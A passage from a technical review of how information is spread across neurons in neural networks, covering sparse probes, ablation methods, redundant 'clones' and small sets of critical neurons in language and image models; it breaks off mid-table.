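Repeating the deletion gives a rough count of the copies. The count also depends on checking which neurons were deleted in each round, because with 50 copies, accuracy can stay at 100% for as many as 50 rounds if each chosen set contains one copy, or as few as five if each contains ten. The gap between chosen and random subsets shrinks as k grows. At k = 410, almost every random subset includes at least one of the 50 copies and the gap disappears, so testing only one value of k can miss the concentration.

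Both tests retrain the probe, so they show what information the layer contains but not whether the network uses it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale and place a successful probe near the lower end. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

### Why an L1 penalty keeps one neuron from a group

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 are exact copies and a probe needs their weights to add up to 4. The L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, is 4 whether the weights are 4 and 0 or 2 and 2. The L2 penalty, which adds up their squares, is 16 in the first case and 8 in the second, so it favours splitting the weight between the two neurons.

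If neuron 2's values are 5% larger, the smallest L1 penalty comes from giving neuron 2 a weight of 3.81 and neuron 1 a weight of zero. Under L2, the weights are 1.90 and 2.00. This small difference between the neurons removes neuron 1 from the L1 list but hardly affects the L2 ranking.

The same thing happens with imperfect copies. At the L1 solution, slightly increasing the size of a chosen neuron's weight would reduce the loss at a rate of exactly λ, which balances the penalty. For an excluded neuron, the rate is at most λ. If neuron 2 equals r times neuron 1 plus unrelated noise, its rate is rλ. For any r below 1, this is less than the penalty, so neuron 2's weight stays at zero. A neuron with a correlation of 0.9 to the chosen one can therefore be an excellent detector and still be missing from the list.

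When several neurons are almost equally good, chance variation in the training sample determines which one the probe keeps. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, trace this result to the statisticians Zou and Hastie, whose remedy, the elastic net, combines the L1 and L2 penalties. An L1 probe can therefore select a single neuron whether the layer contains one perfect neuron or 50 identical copies of it. A short list of selected neurons shows that a few neurons are enough, but not that the code is local.

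### Small sufficient sets in BERT and XLNet

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) looked for duplicate neurons and small sufficient sets of neurons in two early language models, BERT and XLNet. For each model, they joined the 13 layers, counting the input embeddings as one, into a single list of 9,984 neurons.

To find duplicates, Dalvi and colleagues grouped neurons with strongly correlated values, kept one random neuron from each group and trained new classifiers for 11 language tasks. In BERT, this cut the number of neurons by 85%, to an average of 1,488, while average accuracy fell only from 88.3% to 88.2%. They report a 92% reduction for XLNet, but averaged over only the four tasks that label individual words. In their detailed results, the average reduction for XLNet over all 11 tasks is 85%, the same as for BERT.

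The result also doesn't show that 85% of a single layer could be discarded. The residual stream can carry a neuron's value through several layers, so nearly the same value may appear several times in the joined list. The 1,488 remaining neurons are nearly twice the 768 in one layer. A looser grouping gives better evidence of redundancy beyond this repetition, because it left 443 neurons for part-of-speech tagging, fewer than one layer contains. A probe trained on them reached 95.6% accuracy, against 95.7% for the full list.

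Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by the weights of a probe trained with L1 and L2 penalties, a method from their earlier paper *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that kept about 97% of the accuracy achieved with all neurons.

| Task for BERT | Neurons needed | Accuracy with them | Accuracy with all 9,984 |
|---|---|---|---|
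| Do two questions mean the same? | 10 | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 30 | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Part of speech | 290 | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| Dividing a sentence into phrases | 750 | 93.8% | 94.4% |

They concluded from these results that at least 92% of the neurons are redundant for any one task. But their definition of redundancy includes irrelevance, so the 9,974 neurons left out of the first row could contain many copies of the information in the chosen ten, or nothing about the task. Probing random sets of ten neurons would help to tell these cases apart, as would deleting the first ten and choosing again.

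Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked how few dimensions carry grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. They covered 36 languages and compared the last layer of a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. They mainly measured normalised mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about an attribute that the probe removes. They preferred it to accuracy because their probe's accuracy of about 65% in Latin was hardly better than guessing.

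With two chosen dimensions, fastText scored 0.306 on average, about twice BERT's score. Its lead shrank to 0.053 at 50 dimensions. About ten dimensions captured most of the recoverable information in fastText, compared with about 35 of 768 in BERT, so fastText's information is more concentrated in this sense.

Greedy selection has the same weakness as an L1 penalty, because a copy of a dimension already chosen adds little or nothing to the score. The 35 dimensions might have many substitutes. The point at which the curve flattens is also uncertain. The Gaussian assumption fitted some dimensions poorly, and the estimated information sometimes fell as the set grew, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues reported the highest estimate reached so far. Because this curve can never fall, it may flatten either when the set is complete or when the Gaussian fit gets worse.

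### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

The score of a chosen set of neurons depends on both the ranking used to choose them and the classifier trained on them. Antverg and Belinkov showed that earlier work had confused the two. In some of their tests, a Gaussian probe on random neurons beat a linear probe on its own top-ranked neurons. The scores alone would make random order look like the better ranking, but the difference came from the classifier.

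The remedy is to train the same type of classifier on the neurons selected by each ranking, including a random one. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) describes a related mismatch, in which researchers compare probes by how much information they extract, although the purpose is to identify the neurons that carry it.

### More than 100 features in seven language models

Gurnee and colleagues designed their study partly to answer this criticism. They probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, parts of speech and the occupation of a named person. They recorded the activations of neurons inside the feed-forward layers, just after the nonlinear function. Each layer had between 2,048 and 16,384 of these neurons.

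They measured F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of detections that are correct and R is the share of true cases detected. The table shows averages over models and features, using the best layer for each.

| Method of choosing | 1 neuron | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Difference between averages | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Weights of an L1 probe | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
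| Exact search, with time limit | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Gap between best method and random | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

One chosen neuron did better than eight random ones, so these features are concentrated on average. The true gap is probably larger, because the random sets came from a favourable pool. To save computing time, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes only on the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest differences between averages. Guessing can also account for part of the random sets' score, since always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67 for a feature present in half the examples and 0.20 for one present in 11%.

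The fastest method did about as well as the slowest, which took roughly 180 times as long. Methods can score equally because they find the same neurons or because they find different neurons that work equally well, and the average scores don't show which.

Gurnee and colleagues studied how neurons in the early layers respond to 21 compound terms such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They found many neurons that responded to a compound but almost never to either of its words when paired with a different word. In a wider sample of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the values of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed, because each neuron responded to different unrelated phrases.

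This is superposition with a sparse code, in which the feature is distributed over only a few neurons. For most compounds, one to five neurons stood out, but the top 50 all had high F1 scores. This suggests that the feature is concentrated in a few neurons and that many others can partly substitute for them. The test was easy, though, because the probe only had to distinguish each compound from word pairs that shared one of its words.

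In the middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single broad feature, such as French text or code in the Go programming language. To check the French neuron, Gurnee and colleagues set it to zero and measured the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. Loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one, which has 43 times as many neurons. Loss on other languages barely changed. Larger models may spread a feature across more neurons, or their other neurons may be better substitutes for the one removed, but testing one neuron in each model isn't enough to tell which.

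A high F1 score doesn't prove that a neuron is dedicated to one feature. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of its activations in running text were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the test's negative examples to lower the score.

Conversely, a union of simpler features can be mistaken for superposition. Either could explain why one neuron detects a feature badly and five together detect it well. For example, a probe for "athlete" could combine separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and other athletes. In that case only one of the neurons is active for each person, which distinguishes a union from superposition.

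Probes could not read some information well from a small set of neurons. Accuracy at telling false statements from true ones kept improving until the probe had about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90%. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe was detecting unexpected wording rather than falsehood.

The effect of model size varied by feature. Larger models used fewer neurons to represent programming languages and facts about people, but the number used for parts of speech and compound terms changed little. Some simple features, such as whether a word is in capitals, were less concentrated in larger models. One possible reason is that a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, while a small one has a single neuron for all capitals.

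### Two or three dimensions after fine-tuning

*Few Dimensions are Enough* (Fukuhata and Kano, 2025) uses even smaller sets. Fukuhata and Kano fine-tuned BERT for eight language tasks, continuing to train the whole network on each one. During training, the classifier read all 768 dimensions of BERT's summary vector. Afterwards, they tried many random sets of two or three dimensions, ignoring the others and leaving the classifier's weights unchanged. They picked the best sets on validation data and scored them on separate test data.

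| Task | All 768 | Best pair | Best of 75 random triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 88.7% | 87.9% | 87.7% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 90.1% | 89.0% | 87.5% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 83.2% | 75.1% | 71.2% |

Trying 75 of the roughly 75 million possible triples was enough to find one nearly as good as the whole vector for sentiment. Three of the 75 scored at least 94.2% on the validation data. Good triples must therefore be common, which suggests widespread redundancy and is evidence against a special pair of sentiment dimensions.

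Fine-tuning could produce this redundancy. When a classifier computes w·h + b, the gradient of its loss with respect to neuron i's activation is proportional to wᵢ. Training therefore tends to push every neuron with a nonzero weight up for one class and down for the other. Separating two classes takes only one such direction, but the last task in the table has three classes, which may be why it lost the most.

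When Fukuhata and Kano froze BERT's own weights, accuracy on sentiment was only 78.4%, even with two newly trained layers on top. So fine-tuning seems to be largely responsible for spreading the answer over the vector. Fine-tuning may also have influenced which ten neurons Dalvi and colleagues found for comparing questions, because they fine-tuned the models for their sentence tasks but not for their word tasks.

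### Chosen neurons that stand in for larger groups

Cavus and colleagues tested directly whether other neurons can substitute for the ones an L1 probe chooses. They studied "H-neurons", a small set of feed-forward neurons that Gao and colleagues had linked to hallucination. For each question, Cavus and colleagues generated ten answers with Gemma 3 4B, an open language model with 348,160 feed-forward neurons. They kept only questions for which all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong, and trained an L1 probe to tell the two groups apart.

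The table gives the results for three sets of questions. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Questions | Neurons chosen | AUROC | Chosen neurons with a close correlate outside the set | Overlap between resamples | Also top-ranked under L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 10 | 0.82 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
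| Biomedical | 8 | 0.97 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 0.63 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

A "close correlate" of a chosen neuron is another neuron whose correlation with it is above 0.7 or below −0.7. The probe left out at least one close correlate for 19 of the 22 chosen neurons. The overlap between resamples is the number of neurons two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. An overlap of 0.47 between lists of ten means that they share about six neurons. The L2 penalty, which shares weight among correlated neurons, produced almost entirely different rankings (see the L2 column).

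These results fit the account of L1 selection above. The neurons predict hallucination, but at least some of them seem to stand in for larger groups of correlated neurons. The lists aren't arbitrary, since two random sets of ten from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one member. Comparing the correlation figure with the same figure for random neurons would make it more informative, because close correlates may be common throughout these layers. Deleting the chosen neurons and refitting the probe would test more directly whether the correlates can replace them.

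Cavus and colleagues also silenced nine H-neurons while Gemma answered trivia questions. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may not have been specific to those nine neurons.

### The localisation gap in AI-text detection

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) found a similar mixture of concentration and redundancy. They used BERT without fine-tuning to distinguish human writing from the output of six language models, with 7,500 texts for each. Each text had 9,216 values, 768 from each of 12 layers. They fitted an L1 probe 15 times on different splits of the data and kept the neurons selected in at least 80% of the fits.

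This left between 45 and 62 neurons per language model. New probes on these neurons alone were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for probes on all 9,216. When Blicharz and Grunwald instead set the chosen neurons to their average values and kept the full probe unchanged, its accuracy barely fell. These results suggest that a few dozen neurons hold nearly all the information a probe needs, and that other neurons duplicate it.

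The "localisation gap" compares a new probe trained only on the chosen neurons with the full probe, which keeps its original weights while all the other neurons are set to their averages. The full probe can do much worse in this test, even when the chosen neurons hold all the information.

For example, suppose the full probe gives AI texts a score of 10 and human texts a score of −6, and labels any positive score "AI". The average score is 2. If the chosen neurons account for a tenth of the difference between these scores and the others are fixed at their averages, AI texts score 2.8 and human texts 1.2. The probe then labels everything "AI" and is right half the time. A new probe with its threshold at 2 would make no mistakes. A large localisation gap can therefore mean that the full probe spreads its weight over many correlated neurons, as an L2 penalty encourages.

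The same spreading may explain the result of an experiment in which Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the chosen neurons' values for a human text with their values for an AI text. The full probe's answer changed for 1.1% to 8.2% of texts, depending on the language model, compared with 0.1% to 0.8% for random sets of the same size. The chosen neurons thus had at least ten times the influence of random ones, but replacing their values left the answer unchanged for more than nine texts in ten. Blicharz and Grunwald nevertheless describe them as sufficient to drive the probe's predictions.

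### Neurons that recur across models

A chosen neuron is less likely to be an accident of one training run if independently trained models contain a matching one. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for such matches, which they call Rosetta neurons. They ran two models on the same inputs and paired neurons across the models that were each other's closest match by correlation. The language models had up to 30 billion parameters and the vision models up to 5 billion.

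The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as N^α, where N is the total number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total is about 60% lower. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues explain the growth with a model of limited capacity. Features have ranks r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. The network divides a budget proportional to N among them. Each feature gets a purity sᵣ, which measures how far it dominates its best neuron, and the network maximises

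Σᵣ r^(−β) · log(1 + sᵣ)

At the best allocation, a little more purity is worth the same for every feature that receives any. This gives

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r < r₀, and 0 for the rest

The sum of the purities grows as r₀^β, so the cutoff r₀ grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than N. As the network grows, the neurons for important features become cleaner, while a long tail of less important features stays mixed. A single layer can therefore have a nearly local code for some features and a distributed code for others. The observed values of α correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2, but this alone can't confirm the model, because β can be adjusted to fit.

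Separate evidence supports the model's prediction that the two groups of neurons become less alike. In the Pythia models, the output weights of Rosetta neurons favoured fewer tokens as model size increased, while other neurons showed little preference at any size. In image models, Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared one visual feature. The share of neurons for which it answered yes rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others.

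Their most striking example is a neuron for JavaScript code in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They found it using one collection of text and tested it on a separate set of functions in several programming languages. They picked out the functions that activated the neuron most, taking as many as the set was known to contain in JavaScript, and this identified the JavaScript functions with an F1 of 0.98. Random selection scored 0.06, and a neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09.

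The test used new data and no trained probe, so neither overfitting nor a powerful classifier can explain the score. The result is strong evidence that one neuron is enough to identify JavaScript. It doesn't rule out duplicate neurons, and the matching method could hide them. Each neuron can have only one partner, so when several near-copies fit the same partner, only one of them can be matched to it.

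## Deleting neurons while the rest of the network stays fixed

A probe trained on a subset of neurons learns weights suited to that subset, but when a researcher deletes neurons from a working network, the later layers keep the weights they learned with every neuron present. Deleting neurons can therefore show whether the network uses them, which a retrained probe can't. The results are harder to interpret, however, because performance can fall even when the remaining neurons still contain all the information.

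### Lost information or a disturbed readout

In the six-neuron code with copies, all the neurons share a random background level, and a dog adds 1 to neuron 1, 2 to neuron 2 and so on. Suppose the next layer computes

(h₄ + h₅ + h₆) − (h₁ + h₂ + h₃)

The background cancels, so the result is 9 for every dog photograph and 0 for every other photograph, and a threshold of 4.5 classifies them all correctly. If a researcher sets neuron 1 to zero, three neurons count positively but only two negatively, so the background no longer cancels. The result becomes the background plus 10 for a dog and the background alone otherwise. With the same threshold, the network classifies 52.5% of photographs correctly. A new probe on the five remaining neurons would still classify every photograph correctly.

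Deleting neurons can lower performance by removing information or by disturbing the readout. Training a new probe on the surviving neurons helps distinguish these causes. If the probe recovers the lost accuracy, those neurons still contained the information.

### What to put in a deleted neuron's place

The next layer needs a value for every neuron, so deleting a neuron means replacing its value, which is called ablation. The usual replacements are zero, the neuron's average over many inputs (mean ablation) and its value for a different input (resampling). Suppose the neuron's value has average m and variance σ² across inputs, and the next layer multiplies it by a weight w. The table gives the average squared change that each replacement causes in the next layer's sum.

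| Replacement | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Zero | w²(σ² + m²) |
| The neuron's average | w²σ² |
| Its value for another random input | 2w²σ² |

Of all constants, the average causes the smallest mean squared change when it replaces a neuron's value. Zero is much worse for a neuron whose values stay far from zero. For a neuron with mean m = 10 and standard deviation σ = 1, zero causes a mean squared change 101 times as large as the average does. Resampling causes twice the mean squared change that the average does, but it always supplies a value that the neuron actually takes.

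Even replacing a neuron's value with its average can badly disturb the readout. In the dog example, neuron 1 averages 0.5, and fixing it at that value again gives 52.5% accuracy, because the readout depended on neuron 1 varying together with the others, which a constant cannot do.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared these methods in three language models and an image model. They deleted random neurons in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the input. They also tested their own method, which replaces each of a neuron's values with its most common value. The table shows accuracy with half of the attention neurons deleted.

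| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Average | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Values for a random input | 26–30% | 18–27% | 16–25% | 39.3% |

Pochinkov and colleagues attribute the damage partly to lost information and partly to "noise" from unusual values. None of the replacement values carries information about the current input, so the differences between them come from noise alone. In Mistral, the choice of replacement makes a difference of up to 33 percentage points. Resampling did badly partly because the random inputs were meaningless characters, tokens or pixels, or text generated by another model. Values taken from ordinary inputs would probably do less harm.

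The best replacement value also depends on the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that replacing a neuron's output with zero did less damage than replacing it with the neuron's average in image classifiers trained on CIFAR10. Their networks used ReLU, so a neuron can output exactly zero for many inputs. If a neuron outputs 10 for a tenth of the inputs and 0 for the rest, its average is 1, and substituting that average changes its output on every input. Substituting zero changes its output only on the tenth of inputs where it was active, which may explain their result.

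### Normalisation and self-repair

Many language models, including Llama and Qwen, rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it:

yᵢ = gᵢhᵢ / √((h₁² + … + hₙ²)/n)

where gᵢ is a learned constant. Because every neuron contributes to the denominator, deleting one neuron changes the normalised values of all the others. If one neuron has the value 100 and 99 others have the value 1, the denominator is about 10. Setting the large neuron to zero reduces it to about 1, which makes every other normalised value ten times as large. The network may then fail even if the large neuron carried no information about the input.

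Normalisation can also hide some of the damage. If a researcher zeroes half of the neurons in a layer where all activations are equally large, the denominator used in normalisation shrinks by a factor of √2. A score that sums all the neurons then falls to about 71% of its original value instead of 50%. The batch normalisation used in many image classifiers does not have this effect, because it uses fixed averages and scales after training.

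In self-repair, later layers compensate for a deletion. Suppose a neuron contributes 3 to the score of the correct answer and a later layer contributes 1. When the neuron is deleted, the later layer contributes 3 instead, so the total falls only from 4 to 3. If a researcher also holds the later layer at its original output, the total falls to 1. This drop of 3 is the neuron's direct contribution, and the repair is the extra 2 that the later layer would have added. Pochinkov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues on this "hydra effect" in language models trained without dropout, so a network can develop it even if no neurons are removed during training.

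If self-repair keeps the fall in performance small, the later layers must have found the information somewhere else.

### Random deletion from the last layer

The last hidden layer of an image classifier avoids both complications, because only one weighted sum per class follows it. Deleting neurons at random there shrinks all the sums by about the same factor on average, which mostly leaves their order unchanged.

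Doimo and colleagues used this layer for their main experiment. They chose a random set of neurons, which they call a "chunk", set all the others to zero and measured the network's error without retraining any weights. They tested 500 random chunks of each size. One network classified handwritten MNIST digits as odd or even, and two wide convolutional networks classified CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 images.

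Above a critical size, the error followed

error(w) − error_∞ ≈ C/√w

where w is the number of neurons in the chunk, C is a constant and error_∞ is the error of 20 full-width networks working together. Four times as many neurons therefore halve the excess over error_∞, but not the whole error. Below the critical size, the error fell faster.

| Task | Neurons in layer | Critical chunk size | Layer width ÷ critical size |
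|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 512 | About 50 | About 10 |
| CIFAR10 | 512 | About 100 | About 5 |
| CIFAR100 | 1,024 | About 200 | About 5 |

The critical sizes are approximate. An appendix to the paper gives 64 for CIFAR10 and 128 for CIFAR100. Chunks above the critical size also classified almost all the training images correctly. They performed about as well as separately trained networks whose last layer was the same size as the chunk.

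The square-root law suggests that different chunks measure the same features with independent errors, because the random error in an average of w independent measurements falls as 1/√w. But the law does not prove this, because the share of wrong answers need not fall at the same rate as the random error in the scores.

The reconstruction test described earlier gives more direct evidence. Doimo and colleagues examined its residuals, the parts of each neuron's value that the linear map did not predict from a chunk. If a chunk lacks a pattern that many neurons share, those neurons' residuals will be correlated. The residuals were large and correlated for chunks below the critical size, but small and with an average correlation close to zero for chunks above it.

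By the earlier noise-averaging formula, even a tiny correlation in the noise across neurons can make the error level off as the chunks grow. These networks' error kept falling, which is evidence against much shared noise.

Doimo and colleagues conclude that a wide layer contains several "clones" of the same representation. Their results would look much the same whether groups of neurons copied one another exactly, as the name suggests, or each neuron mixed a moderate number of shared patterns and added its own noise. In both cases, almost any large enough subset of the neurons contains the necessary information, and the network's existing weights can use it.

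### Weight decay and zero training error

Clones appeared only under certain training conditions, one of which was weight decay. When Doimo and colleagues trained the same CIFAR10 network without weight decay, the error no longer followed the square-root law and the residuals remained correlated. Weight decay may help because, like the L2 penalty described earlier, it favours spreading the weight across equally good neurons.

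The network also had to classify its training images without error. In the CIFAR10 network, the residual correlations fell until about epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), when the full layer reached zero training error. Over the next 20 epochs, random chunks of 128 and 256 neurons also reached zero training error. Test error fell during both stages, but mostly during the first.

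A layer's redundancy seems to depend on the capacity of the earlier layers as well as its own width. Widening only the last layer of a narrow CIFAR10 network left its test error almost unchanged. In another network, Doimo and colleagues kept the last layer at 128 neurons and widened the earlier layers. A random 16 of those 128 neurons were then enough to classify almost all the training images.

### Networks that memorise are more fragile

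Morcos and colleagues show that a network can reach zero training error without being robust to the deletion of neurons. They gave some or all of the training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising. After training, they deleted neurons in random order by setting each to zero, and measured accuracy on the training images. In the convolutional networks, they deleted whole feature maps, each containing one filter's values at every position in the image.

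All the networks classified their training images almost perfectly before any neurons were deleted. On MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet, those that had learned random labels lost accuracy faster than the others as neurons were removed. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network needs.

The same pattern appeared without random labels. The researchers trained 200 identically designed networks on CIFAR10 images, varying only the starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images were also more robust to deletion than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. The researchers averaged the random-label results over ten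 random orders of deletion, so one lucky order can't explain the difference in those tests.

Dropout gave the networks limited protection against deletion. Networks that had memorised random labels kept their accuracy until the share of deleted neurons reached the dropout rate, then lost it quickly. Morcos and colleagues propose that such a network makes only as many copies of the same information as it needs to withstand dropout during training. With five copies and a dropout rate of 30%, dropout removes all five at once about 0.2% of the time. Deleting 80% of the neurons after training removes all five about 33% of the time.

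In networks trained on the true labels, the dropout rate made little difference to robustness. Nanda and colleagues similarly found that dropout hardly changed the accuracy of probes retrained on random subsets of neurons.

### Selective neurons and single classes

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether a neuron that responds mainly to one class matters more than other neurons. They measured

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

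where μ_max is the neuron's average value for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a neuron that responds to only one class scores 1.

A neuron's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much deleting it raised the test loss. The rank correlation was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR10, so on CIFAR10 deleting more selective neurons tended to raise the loss less. That negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. The results were similar for a measure of how much information a neuron's value gives about all the classes together.

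However, overall accuracy can hide a large effect on a single class. If deleting a neuron leaves the network unable to recognise one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) looked at the classes separately and found that some individual neurons are important for the accuracy of particular classes. A selective neuron may therefore be very important for its own class even if deleting it barely changes overall accuracy.

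### Why two tests of ResNet50 disagree

Two studies tested different things in versions of ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Doimo and colleagues found no clones, even when the last hidden layer had 8,192 neurons, four times the standard width. Nanda and colleagues reported diffuse redundancy in the standard ResNet50.

| | Test for clones | Test for diffuse redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | The network's original weights | A new linear probe |
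| Task | ImageNet's 1,000 classes | Mainly other tasks, with 10 to 102 classes |
| Criterion | Square-root law, near-zero training error, accurate reconstruction and uncorrelated residuals | Usually at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy |

The readout matters because a probe can adjust its weights after a deletion, as in the example with dogs. The task matters because a linear classifier for ten classes depends on at most nine directions in the layer, while one for 1,000 classes can depend on 999. But Nanda and colleagues also saw the redundancy pattern when they trained probes on ImageNet, so the task can't fully explain it.

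Much of the disagreement comes from the criterion. The widest ResNet50 classified 79.5% of new images correctly, so a subset that kept 90% of that accuracy could have an error of 28.4% instead of 20.5%. A clone must meet a much stricter standard. The widest ResNet50 still misclassified about 8% of its training images, so even the full layer failed the condition that Doimo and colleagues set for clones. Random chunks of 4,096 neurons also failed to reconstruct all the relevant variation in the layer. The reconstruction used newly fitted weights, so the fixed readout can't explain that failure.

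The two results are therefore compatible. A random subset of the layer can hold enough information for fairly accurate classification without being equivalent to the whole layer. Testing both readouts on the same subsets, with ImageNet's own classes, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the fixed weights.

### Half of a language model's last layer

Takeshita and colleagues tried a similar deletion in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They removed the first or last half of the neurons in the final hidden layer, rather than a random half, along with the output weights connected to those neurons. They kept the other output weights unchanged. The table gives the scores on three tests.

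| Test | Llama, full | Llama, halved | Qwen, full | Qwen, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions | 0.681 | 0.580–0.586 | 0.718 | 0.709 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics problems | 0.764 | 0.009–0.014 | 0.766 | 0.011–0.045 |
| SQuAD v2: questions about a passage | 51.87 | 50.07 | 50.12 | 50.07 |

On SQuAD v2, the halved models scored only what a system would score by declining every question, even though this was 96.5% and 99.9% of their original scores. Such a system scores 50.07, because 5,945 of the 11,873 questions in the development set (50.07%) have no answer in the passage. No system can score lower, because the scoring method chooses the most favourable confidence threshold for declining. The full models scored barely above this minimum, and after correction for it, the halved models kept none of their performance.

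Takeshita and colleagues report that both models kept more than 80% of their scores on three of the six tests: SQuAD v2, HellaSwag and MMLU. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage. All its reported scores are identical to those for MMLU, which suggests a copying error. MMLU is the only clear success. After correcting for guessing, which would score 0.25, Llama kept about 77% of its MMLU score and Qwen about 98%.

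A small disturbance can do more damage on GSM8K than on MMLU. An MMLU answer is one choice among four letters, while a GSM8K answer is a long series of choices among more than 100,000 tokens, and one mistake can ruin the rest of the solution. If a solution has 100 tokens, a 4.2% chance of a fatal error at each token is enough to reduce the score from 0.764 to 0.01. The collapse on GSM8K could therefore come from a small loss at each step. Training new output weights for the remaining half of the neurons would show whether the loss came from missing information or from the old weights.

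### A few neurons that disable a language model

Random deletion does little damage in many of these experiments, but deleting a few carefully chosen neurons can disable a language model. Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such neurons in 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to each model's input 100 times and ranked the neurons by how much their values changed. They then set neurons to zero in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

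Between 3 and 45 neurons were enough in every model. The table gives four examples.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Perplexity rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B and about 2,200-fold in the 72-billion-parameter model. The paper's abstract wrongly attributes the larger rise to the 72-billion-parameter model.

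Lost information can't explain the largest of these figures, a perplexity of 3.86 million. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a model with no information that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model did worse than this because the deletion had disturbed the readout so badly that the model gave extremely low probabilities to the correct tokens.

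For their random baseline, Qin and colleagues deleted up to 1,000 random neurons from three models of about 70 billion parameters, averaging the results of ten trials. Perplexity rose gradually and only modestly. Deleting the neurons with the largest values did more damage than random deletion but did not cause the same collapse.

Qin and colleagues describe the collapse as a sharp transition, in which the model keeps working after losing several critical neurons and then fails suddenly. They infer that the neurons work as a group and partly compensate for one another. But they deleted the neurons cumulatively, so if a model fails when the third neuron is deleted, deleting that neuron alone might have been enough. Deleting each neuron separately would test this. Earlier work they cite gives some reason to expect such single points of failure, because changing one weight severely damaged a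 language model. That weight was in the matrix that writes a feed-forward layer's output back to the residual stream, where most of their critical neurons were also located.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, used a different method to find what they call "keystone neurons". They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task, and looked for neurons that were among the most active in their part of the network on all four. They then set the highest-ranked ones to zero. They found mostly the same neurons when they used other prompts of the same kinds. The table compares deleting the keystone neurons with deleting an equal number of random ones.

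| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-1B-IT |
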